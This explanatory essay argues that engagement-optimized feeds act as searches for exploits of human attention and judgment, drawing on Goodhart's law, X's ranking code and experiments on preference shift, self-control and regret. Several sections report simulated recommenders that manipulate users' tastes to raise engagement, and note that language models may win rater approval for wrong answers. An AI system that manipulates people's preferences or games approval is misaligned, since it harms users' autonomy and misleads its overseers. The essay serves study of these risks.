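# Engagement-optimized recommender and content systems as searches for exploits of human attention

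## What does it mean to call a feed a search for exploits of attention?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting how that person will behave. Facebook's news feed, YouTube's homepage, Netflix's rows of films and TikTok's stream of short videos all come from recommender systems. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query, so the selection is already there when someone opens the app. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*, defines the term more broadly, as any automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or decide its prominence, including in search results.

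Recommender systems exist because there is far more content than anyone could be shown. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe the usual design in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. The system narrows a pool of possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, scores each one mostly on predicted user behavior, and shows the highest-scoring items.

An engagement signal is a recorded behavior such as a click, a second of watching, a like, a reply or a return visit. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the feed code that X (formerly Twitter) published in 2026 predicts fifteen of these signals for every candidate post. Eleven are behaviors X presumably wants more of, including likes, replies, reposts, profile clicks and dwell time (how long someone lingers on a post). The other four are complaints: "not interested", mute, block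 and report.

A platform can optimize engagement without asking users what they wanted. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behavior that arises in normal use and that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimizes in place of something it wants but cannot measure directly.

Companies tune these systems with A/B tests, experiments that give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare their behavior. Suppose that, out of a million users, half get a red notification badge and half get a grey one. If the red group opens the app noticeably more often, the color caused the difference, because chance alone decided who got which. The company keeps red and tests the next change against it. Thousands of these tests in a row, each starting from the last winning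 version, amount to a search through possible products, guided by whatever number the company compares. Some firms also run holdback experiments, which keep some users on an old version to measure the combined effect of many later changes.

### Why a proxy comes apart from its goal

A user may reply to a post out of anger, click on one just to find out what it is about, or watch a video out of temptation (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*). Dwell time is an especially suspect signal. When Twitter released an earlier version of its code, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* warned that optimizing for dwell would amplify trashy content that people can't help staring at but would never repost. That version did not appear to use dwell predictions, but the 2026 code does.

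A click is some evidence of value and a like is better evidence, but neither measures value exactly. These signals may be good enough when a system optimizes for them lightly, but they become less reliable when it optimizes for them hard. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

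*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) expresses Goodhart's law mathematically. An option's measured score M is the sum of how good it really is, G, and a discrepancy, ξ, so M = G + ξ. A very high M can come from a high G or a large ξ, so choosing only options with a very high M selects for both. Which one dominates depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur.

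If G and ξ both follow the bell curve, optimizing harder keeps helping, although the correlation between score and goal among the top options falls extremely slowly toward zero. The outcome is worse if G has a ceiling and ξ follows a power law, which makes very large values much more common. As optimization increases, the true value of the selected options then rises at first, falls sharply, and ends up no better than that of options drawn at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when extra optimization is useless and strong when it does harm. If the goal has the heavier tail, however, top scores are an excellent guide to it. The effect of optimizing a feed therefore depends a lot on whether the rare extreme post is more often exceptionally good or just exceptionally effective at getting clicks.

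When the discrepancies between proxy and goal are heavy-tailed, picking more selectively than about the top half can be counterproductive even at a correlation of 0.9, which is high by the standards of social science. A feed that shows ten posts out of a thousand candidates is picking the top 1%, and doing that safely takes a correlation of about 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a toy recommender. Its one user has a fixed underlying taste, but the user's requests drift toward what the software has already served, and the designers underestimate this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure and the true goal correlated at 0.8. The best algorithm by the true goal scored 56,539 on that goal, while the best by the designers' measure scored only 986 on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the simulation is not compelling evidence that the law applies in practice. But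 it shows that even when a measure correlates well with the true goal overall, the algorithm that scores best on the measure can do badly on the goal.

Most of these theorems assume that ξ is independent of G, which seems doubtful for feeds. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. It finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the goal and the discrepancy are both light-tailed, but it gives an example of over-optimization when the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. Whether a real feed has light or heavy tails is an empirical question.

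The gap between proxy and goal can open in several ways. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four, following Manheim and Garrabrant:

- **Regressional.** The correlation is imperfect, so the winner on the proxy disappoints, as basketball players would if a team drafted them on height alone.
- **Causal.** Proxy and goal share a cause, and pushing on the proxy leaves the goal where it was. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that scores written answers as a stand-in for their real quality. Informative answers tend to be long, so the model may come to reward length, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better.
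- **Extremal.** Strong optimization reaches options unlike any on which the correlation held.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody games the measure. In a feed this is often a creator, a person or firm that makes content for a platform and adapts it to what the platform rewards.

Extremal failure matters most for the argument below, because a proxy can look perfectly sound under weak optimization and then break abruptly under strong.

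### The analogy with adversarial inputs

An adversarial input to a machine-learning model is one that somebody has altered, usually slightly, by searching for a change that makes the model answer wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image, chosen to maximize a network's error, makes the network misclassify it, and that the same change can fool another network trained on different data. The search calculates how a small shift in each pixel would change the model's probabilities, shifts the pixels to favor a wrong answer, and repeats if necessary, until the network classifies as a truck what a person still sees as a bear. With one such method, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, drove a simple classifier of handwritten digits to an error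 rate of 99.9%. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on ordinary data but fail on inputs that almost never occur in it.

In this analogy, a person takes the place of the network, and a company's recommender and A/B tests take the place of the pixel search. The altered images become posts, thumbnails and layouts, and the wrong label becomes another forty minutes of scrolling. In both cases, a search finds an input that produces a wrong response, which for the person is one they would disown.

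The analogy is loose in at least two places. One is that nobody can compute the effect of each pixel through a human brain. A search can get around this by fitting a model to records of human behavior and optimizing against the model, which is roughly what a recommender does. Scientists at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, deliberately did something similar in laboratory games where a machine learned from players' choices how to steer them (*AI's influence on human decision making*, CSIRO, 2021).

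People also seem much harder to fool with small changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed volunteers pairs of nearly identical pictures with different adversarial alterations and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. With no time limit, the volunteers tended to choose the same picture as the networks, but only about three to seven percentage points more often than chance. Human vision is evidently not immune to such alterations, but they routinely change a network's answer.

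### Exploits, optimizers and strength

An attention exploit is content or design that raises engagement in a way the person would reject on reflection. The standard is what the person says, after consideration, they want or were glad to have seen. A documentary that keeps someone up until two is not an exploit if they recommend it to friends the next day. A series that someone finishes only because they have already spent six hours on it is more likely to be one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) uses a similar sunk-cost case to show how software that maximizes engagement could manipulate people without any designer intending it. Distinguishing exploits from good matches in practice requires separate tests.

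Carroll and colleagues analyze manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The definition of an attention exploit requires neither intent nor covertness. An exploit can arise without anyone intending it, and it can keep users scrolling even when they know how the app works on them.

An optimizer is any process that tries options and keeps those that score better. Examples include a trained model, a series of A/B tests, and a market of creators who copy whatever did well last week. Optimizer strength is how far a process can raise its score on a fixed target, given its model, data, number of trials and range of options. The target has to be fixed because a platform that switches from counting clicks to counting survey answers is running a different search, so a change in what users see is then little evidence of the optimizer's strength.

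How far ahead a system optimizes also matters. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender cannot make someone addicted in a single step, but a capable system that optimizes over many steps could gradually change a person.

### Attention and judgment

Attention is what a person looks at and for how long, while judgment is what a person believes or approves of. People can give something attention without approving of it, as when a driver slows down to look at a wreck.

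Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that feeds favor quick reactions almost by construction. Fast, emotional responses are more frequent and easier to predict than deliberate ones, so a system that learns to predict behavior mostly learns to predict those responses. Lerman wants researchers to stop treating behavior, preference and value as interchangeable. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a handbook chapter on manipulative interfaces, makes a related distinction between perceiving and comprehending something and then judging and deciding. It treats both stages as open to commercial exploitation.

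When an exploit captures someone's attention, their judgment is still usable as evidence. If asked, they may well say the evening they spent on the feed was a waste. An exploit of judgment damages that evidence, because a person misled by a message will sincerely report that they agree with it. Calling this an exploit requires a more demanding standard, such as what the person would think after learning how the message came about, or with more information and more time to deliberate.

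### The argument in four premises

In an early version of this argument, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon described the big feeds as the target of one of the world's most powerful optimization processes, aimed at metrics that correlate only weakly with what users care about. They concluded that the result was extremely addictive software with wide social damage, but in a note added in 2021 they conceded that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users shape to their own stated goals, makes the same basic complaint. It reports that most platforms rank by predicted engagement and that this often conflicts with what users explicitly want, although platforms have begun to add other signals.

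The broader claim being tested here is that stronger optimizers would find more potent exploits of human judgment. Inferring this from the history of feeds requires four premises.

1. Tuning against behavior found things that capture behavior against reflective judgment.
2. The optimization did the finding.
3. Stronger optimization finds more potent ones.
4. What holds for attention carries over to judgment.

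Heavy use cannot establish premise 1, since people also spend hours on things they love. Better evidence would be an experiment in which people randomly assigned to a more heavily tuned version engage with it more but rate it lower afterward, or in which people pay to remove a feature they keep using. If engagement and considered approval rose together, that would count against the premise. The size of the effect matters as much as its direction, because a feature that takes up two minutes a day that people regret satisfies premise 1 but gives very little support to the rest of the argument.

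Premise 2 is about whether optimization deserves credit for finding a technique. If the technique appears in a designer's memo or a century-old newspaper before it appears in a feed, optimization at most selected and spread it. A pattern would be good evidence for the premise if nobody proposed it, it appeared after a company set a new target, and it faded when the target changed. Many cases will presumably fall in between, with people supplying the candidates and tests choosing among them. That would weaken the extrapolation, because a better way of choosing among human ideas does not by itself produce new ones.

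Testing premise 3 requires comparisons that hold the optimization target fixed while increasing the size of the model, the amount of data, the number of trials or the range of options. A widening gap between what people do and what they endorse would support the premise. If engagement and approval rose together, that would suggest better matching instead. If engagement leveled off despite much stronger systems, that would suggest that the search had nothing left to find or that users had no more time. Goodhart's law does not settle the question, because the answer depends on the tails of the distributions involved.

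The possibility of extremal failure also makes a flat record hard to interpret. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly warns that its own trends may break down once models can actively manipulate the measure, which the models it tested were too weak to do. A flat record is therefore evidence against a steady climb in potency, but much weaker evidence against a sudden jump. This reasoning could excuse any null result, so anyone who relies on it should give some account of when to expect the jump.

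The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the premise least connected to feeds as they are. One reason to doubt it is that a platform measures attention every second but seldom observes whether a post changed what somebody believes, and an optimizer has trouble improving what it doesn't measure. Systems that learn from approval do get this kind of feedback. Carroll and colleagues note that developers tune language models to win human raters' approval, and that an authoritative tone may win approval for wrong answers.

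Premise 4 would gain support if searches aimed at belief or approval moved people to positions they abandon after learning how the message was produced, and if stronger optimizers moved them further. Evidence against it would include people who scroll for hours without changing their beliefs, or persuasion that gets stronger only when its facts get better.

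## How does a recommender carry out the search?

A feed has to pick a handful of posts out of millions before the user notices a delay, so it works in stages, starting with rough selection that takes little computation. Whatever the user does next becomes training data for later choices.

### From millions of posts to one screen

The first stage, candidate generation, discards almost everything. Kalra (2023), in *Algorithmic Drivers of Hate Speech on Social Media*, describes how one of India's largest social media platforms does this. Each day the software cuts about 2 million posts per language to 10,000 candidates for each user. A second model then scores and ranks the top 100 of those more carefully, which is about one in 20,000 of the original posts.

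*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the standard design for this stage, which has two "towers". One neural network turns each user into a list of numbers, and another turns each item into a list of the same length. To measure a match, the software multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. Suppose the first number stood for comedy and the second for politics. A user at (0.9, 0.1) and a comedy sketch at (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, while the same user and a party speech at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.18. In practice, the networks fit the dimensions to past behavior without anyone choosing them, and some may not correspond to anything with a name.

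In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used the code that X released in 2025 to follow a single reply through the rest of the process. The software gathers about 1,700 candidates, partly from accounts the viewer follows and partly from about 35 other sources. It drops duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the viewer has already seen. It then looks up information about each remaining post and its author, which a model uses to predict the viewer's behavior. The software combines these predictions into one ranking score using a weighted sum. By default, it multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the post's author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from an account the viewer doesn't follow keeps about 56% of its score. It then shows the top posts, mixed with ads and account suggestions.

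A recommender guesses how a user will respond to a post from how similar people responded to similar posts, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. According to the essay, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. A recommender's advantage therefore comes from estimating small probabilities slightly more accurately across a great many posts and users.

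X (2026) says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its current feed. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, now predicts how a user will respond to a post from the record of what they have liked, replied to and shared. If similar users tend to reply to angry posts, the model predicts a higher probability that this user will reply to one. Nobody at the company needs to know that angry posts draw replies or write a rule that favors them. This is some support for the premise that optimization finds what draws engagement, although at this stage it can only find which existing posts do so.

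### The ranking score

The formula that X publishes is short:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the behavior)

To score an item, the recommender multiplies the probability of each predicted behavior by that behavior's weight and adds the results. Suppose a feed counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 10. Item A has a 0.05 probability of a like and a 0.01 probability of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Item B has a 0.10 probability of a like and a 0.002 probability of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. Item A ranks first, although the user is twice as likely to like item B.

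The order depends on the weights. Item A ranks first only if a reply counts for more than 6.25 likes. Platforms change these weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Complaints are added to the same score with negative weights. If item A had a 1 in 2,000 chance of drawing a report, and a report counted −100, its score would drop to 0.10 and item B would rank first.

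The weights are the company's judgment of what each behavior is worth, so making the predictions more accurate can't correct a bad judgment. In the example, a model that predicted every probability exactly would still rank item A first.

### Logging, retraining and exploration

The software logs what it showed and how the user responded, and the company retrains the models on these logs. The logs matter a great deal because, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave much more alike than two copies of one algorithm trained on different data.

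The logs are also biased by which posts the system showed and where it placed them. People pay more attention to whatever is at the top, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the sixth, and engineers have to correct for this. Posts that nobody saw are a harder problem because they leave no record. If an early model wrongly predicts that someone dislikes cooking videos, the system stops showing them, so the logs never include the clicks that would reveal the mistake.

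The remedy is exploration, which means occasionally showing items that don't have the best predicted score in order to learn about them. Engineers call the standard methods bandit algorithms, after a gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds, who must divide his coins between testing machines and playing the best one so far. One common method ranks each option by an optimistic estimate. Suppose an established video gets likes 5% of the time over a million views, while a new one has 4 likes from 100 views. The new video's estimate is only 4%, but with so little data its true rate could easily be 7% or 8%, so the algorithm shows it some more. As views accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks, and the algorithm either keeps showing the video or drops it, depending on how well it does.

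Exploration strengthens the search by letting the system find high-scoring items it would have missed by relying on its earlier data alone. It works the same way whether the system finds a hobby the user will love or a format the user struggles to stop using.

### The company and its creators search too

The model searches only among items that already exist, using weights the company has set. The company runs a slower search of its own, using A/B tests to compare weights, layouts, notifications and new models. X's 2025 release contains 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default. Bekavac and Mayer note that X sets the real values outside the code and that these can differ between experiment groups, so the company can test two sets of weights on live users at once.

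A recommender has little choice but to try out ranking changes, because a post's ranking score doesn't directly measure how many people will see it. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that the resulting gain in reach could have been smaller or larger than that, since users respond to what they see and their responses change the ranking. Measuring the actual gain would require an A/B test.

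Creators run a third search, over what to make, and only this one adds new content to the pool. The feedback they get is noisy. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, an account's most viewed video has on average 64 times the views of its median video on TikTok, and 40 times on YouTube. One creator can learn little from a single hit, but thousands of creators copying each other's hits can learn more, even if none of them understands why a format works.

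Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this competition mathematically. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality and how much in tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but quality pleases users and tricks annoy them, and tricks are the cheaper way to gain engagement. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that is still worth that user's time. In the simplest version:

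engagement = quality + tricks

value to the user = quality − tricks ÷ tolerance + baseline

The baseline is the value to the user of an item made with no effort. If the baseline and the user's tolerance for tricks are both 1, a creator who invests nothing in quality can use 1 unit of tricks before the user leaves. A creator who invests 0.5 in quality can use 1.5 units and reaches an engagement of 2. Higher quality lets a creator use more tricks, so when all users have the same tolerance, items with more tricks also have at least as much quality. By this account, competition should produce good videos with lurid thumbnails.

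Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than random recommendations would if all users have the same tolerance and zero-effort content has a positive baseline value. When tricks cost nothing, creators add them until users gain nothing from the visit. Under random recommendations, creators gain nothing from effort, so they make none and users get the baseline value of 1. If zero-effort content is worth nothing, both systems leave users with zero, and if users differ in tolerance, either system can be better for them.

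Two other results are less intuitive. When users are identical, making tricks take more effort lowers the quality of the content people consume, because creators still need tricks to win and must divert effort to them. When users differ enough, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators adapt to whichever rule the platform uses.

The model also limits the harm to users, because it assumes they can tell in advance what an item is worth to them and skip anything with negative value. At worst, they gain nothing from a visit. An attention exploit in the full sense requires users who are worse at judging items in advance or skipping the harmful ones.

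Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between quality and tricks using survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, measuring tricks by an author's perceived anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was weak in both the ranked feed (0.13) and the chronological one (0.09). Likes are also a strange measure of quality here, because the same correlations would appear if anger simply attracted likes.

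### Planning beyond the next click

The ranking score described so far is myopic, meaning that it values each item by the response to that item alone. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time, can value an item by everything that follows. It typically maximizes a discounted sum:

value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward now, r₂ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a cliffhanger clip would keep someone watching for 10 minutes tonight and 2 tomorrow, while a documentary would keep them watching for 8 minutes on both days. A myopic system (γ = 0) picks the clip. At γ = 0.9, the clip is worth 11.8 and the documentary 15.2, so the system picks the documentary. Planning ahead may well serve users better, if people tend to come back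 to things they were glad to have seen.

It is unclear how much real feeds use reinforcement learning. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) cite work led by YouTube and Meta, among others, and say it brought significant gains in real-world performance. Four years later, De Pasquale and colleagues call reinforcement learning for recommenders largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Both could be right if companies use it for parts of a feed but seldom for the whole. Delayed and sparse feedback also makes it hard to train recommenders on long-term goals.

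### Changing the user instead of the recommendation

A system that benefits from future engagement can raise it either by learning what the user likes or by making the user easier to please. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the second kind of effect auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. In a feed, individual users' interests may change, or users who are hard to predict may leave.

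Even a myopic system, which is trained to maximize only immediate reward, can learn to act for future reward if an outer loop selects among learners. Krueger and colleagues found this in a simple repeated game. A player that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, so a player that counts only the current round should never cooperate. Myopic learners trained on their own almost never did. The researchers then trained many of them in parallel and added an outer loop, which at intervals replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth. Large groups trained this way often learned to cooperate. The outer loop had selected for learners that gave up points now for more later, although each was trained to maximize only the current round's score.

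Krueger and colleagues next built a toy news recommender. Showing an article increases the simulated reader's interest in that topic, and readers who like what they see visit more often. With the outer loop, prediction accuracy rose faster, readers' interests moved faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. At the same level of accuracy, the outer loop produced more drift than ordinary training when the recommender was more than 60% accurate, and less drift below that. This fits the idea that only fairly capable systems respond to such an incentive, though the evidence comes from one simulated world. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation and tested whether a change in training would increase it.

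A company's A/B tests could plausibly act as an outer loop of this kind. If a company runs two versions for a month and keeps the one with more return visits, it will favor a version that made its users easier to retain, even if the model predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test this on a real platform. As a countermeasure, they tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

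Carroll and colleagues simulated a long-horizon recommender, which uses reinforcement learning to plan ahead explicitly. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle. Most users start near the same point, but users with tastes in two other regions choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. Over ten rounds, the long-horizon recommender moved users far from their starting tastes and concentrated them in one region. It produced 7.49 units of engagement, compared with 5.71 for a myopic recommender. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same choices by the users' original tastes, the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. The myopic recommender also shifted users' tastes, but less. A long-horizon recommender trained with a penalty for such shifts scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by original tastes.

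Original taste is an imperfect standard, since it would treat coming to love jazz as a harm. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also scored the systems against the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations. The long-horizon system again did worse (−1.09 against 2.01). A more serious limitation is that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. The simulation therefore shows that a system can increase engagement while serving users worse, but not how often this happens. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice.

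*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the nearest field evidence, a randomized experiment on a major short-video platform. To encourage people to go to bed, the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Their usage stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

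Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. The recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they would watch it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the feed kept serving related videos afterward. If they are right, the campaign revealed an existing taste rather than inducing a preference shift. The higher usage alone could also mean that the boosted videos created the taste, but Luo and colleagues favor their explanation partly because of how the feed's contents changed and how the effect varied with users' earlier exposure to such videos. Under either explanation, a few nights of unusual data on a real feed led to weeks of extra use that nobody at the platform had intended.

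## How can an exploit be told from a good recommendation?

Some heavy use results from good recommendations. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalized rankings left consumers substantially better off than one bestseller list for everyone, though some gained much more than others. They measured consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Economists usually infer this from people's choices, assuming that people choose what they want.

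### A model of impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user for whom that assumption fails. Two systems share control of the session. The impulsive system reacts only to the item on the screen, while the reflective system weighs the whole visit against other uses of the time. After each item, with probability p, the impulsive system carries the user straight on to the next one, regardless of the reflective system's judgment. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness, the quality that makes people keep eating potato chips.

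The reflective system's appetite is limited. After each item, it wants another with probability q. An item it wants is worth v on average, and every item takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Once the appetite is gone, further items are worth nothing but still cost W. This gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted and the second covers the part that impulse added. Users know these averages and stay away if a visit would leave them worse off.

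In the simplest case, q = 0, so the user wants exactly one item and continues after each item only on impulse, with probability p. The expected session length is then 1/(1 − p) items. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average session from 2 items to 10, even though the items are no better.

Suppose the one wanted item is worth 11 and each item takes time worth 1. At p = 0.5, the user gains 10 from the wanted item and loses 1 on unwanted ones, for a net gain of 9. At p = 0.9, the loss is 9, leaving a net gain of 1. Just above p = 0.909, when sessions average 11 items, visits stop being worthwhile and the user quits. The company sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

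If impulse plays no part (p = 0) and the user's appetite grows until q = 0.9, sessions again average 10 items, but each visit is worth 100 instead of 1. A company that measures only session length can't distinguish the two cases. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the company sincerely wants to make its users happy. It still goes wrong because it treats behavior as a record of what users want.

A moreish video may also be a better one for the viewer. If value and moreishness rise together, welfare can rise with engagement at first and then fall while engagement keeps rising, as in the strong form of Goodhart's law.

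Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, meaning that it makes users want more, or it holds their interest for longer but gives less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

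Users could try to retrain the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users as having a reflective system that controls whether they start a session but not how long it lasts. Suppose someone wants calm music for work, but listens to 4 tracks when the music is calm and 10 when it is livelier. A platform that maximizes listening will keep offering them lively music until they refuse it more than 60% of the time. If they refuse it less often, they will look to the platform like someone who prefers lively music.

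### Asking people, and slowing them down

The obvious test is to ask users what they want and compare their answers with what they do. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. Because they wanted to learn how users explain this gap, they screened out four people who didn't show it, so the study offers little evidence of how common the gap is.

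Regret is a more specific measure, because it concerns a session that happened. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes an earlier study of 86,402 sessions of app use. How meaningful or problematic a session felt depended on whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit, and the session's length predicted neither feeling. This counts against treating long sessions as a sign of exploitation. Regret also depends on what people imagine they would have done instead, and they may imagine a more productive evening than they would really have had.

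Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking how satisfaction changes with session length. In their model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if impulse tends to outlast appetite (p is greater than q), and eventually rises if appetite tends to outlast impulse. They warn against simply minimizing regret, because people who never open the app have no regret.

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether people in a hurry act in ways they wouldn't endorse. They looked at favoritism toward one's own group, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions. In a lab experiment, 981 people each chose four movies from recommendations by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a slower clock. Participants chose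 about 18% of the movies recommended by people outside their own group. The rate for movies recommended by their own group was 1.4 percentage points higher among unhurried participants and 3.1 points higher among rushed ones.

Agan and colleagues then trained a recommender on each set of choices. The one trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the rest, compared with about one place for the one trained on unhurried choices. A second experiment, on 753 white men, found no significant favoritism in choices at either speed. The recommenders trained on those choices still favored the men's own group, by 3.3 places for rushed choices and 1.9 for unhurried ones.

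Agan and colleagues also asked 662 American Facebook users to rate how much they wanted to see posts near the top of their News Feed. Among posts that users wanted equally, Facebook ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. The researchers detected no favoritism in "People You May Know", where users decide more deliberately whom to add as a friend. The results were similar for religion among 200 users in India, with a difference of 1.11 places in News Feed.

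In a subset of 104 American users, own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. The share Facebook showed fell between what users said they wanted and what they engaged with, as one would expect if Facebook learned partly from hasty behavior. But a shift of one place in a feed is small, and the two Facebook algorithms differ in other ways besides how carefully people use them. The study also measured bias in ranking, not time users didn't want to spend. Lerman cites related evidence that ranking for engagement can amplify divisive posts while making users less satisfied.

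*Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a large field experiment on Facebook that changed how people chose news pages, as well as asking what they wanted. Users saw a simple screen that prompted them to actively choose which pages to follow. The pages they followed became less partisan, and the change persisted. These deliberate choices also matched users' stated preferences better than their habitual choices had.

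### Paying for limits

Paying for help to use an app less is stronger evidence than saying you use it too much. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a three-month experiment in 2020 that tracked the time about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Randomly chosen participants could set daily limits for each app. These limits took effect the next day and usually couldn't be overridden on the spot.

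Seventy-eight percent of participants set limits strict enough to restrict their use and kept using them into the final weeks, though nobody paid them to. Access to the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues also offered randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is habit-forming, so using an app less now makes it easier to use it less later.

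Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people without self-control problems would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, a 31% reduction. The limits experiment supports 22 of those minutes fairly directly. The rest depends on assumptions about how habits build up over time.

Individuals also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An app could therefore be a good match for one user and a serious problem for another, even if both use it for the same amount of time.

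Participants without the limits or the payments used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of 4%. Even this small error matters for the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which users quit as soon as they expect a visit to leave them worse off. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep coming back past that point.

Simply offering the tool would probably have had a smaller effect, because the participants had volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and the surveys guided them toward limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal. The experiment also took place at the start of the pandemic and before short-form video had spread so widely, so the effect may be different now.

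A more basic limitation is that the experiment never varied the recommender, so it couldn't measure how much use optimization caused. The 31% estimates how much use comes from self-control problems, which can arise without a recommender. Many participants also said they ate too much unhealthy food, which no feed had selected for them.

### Paying people to leave

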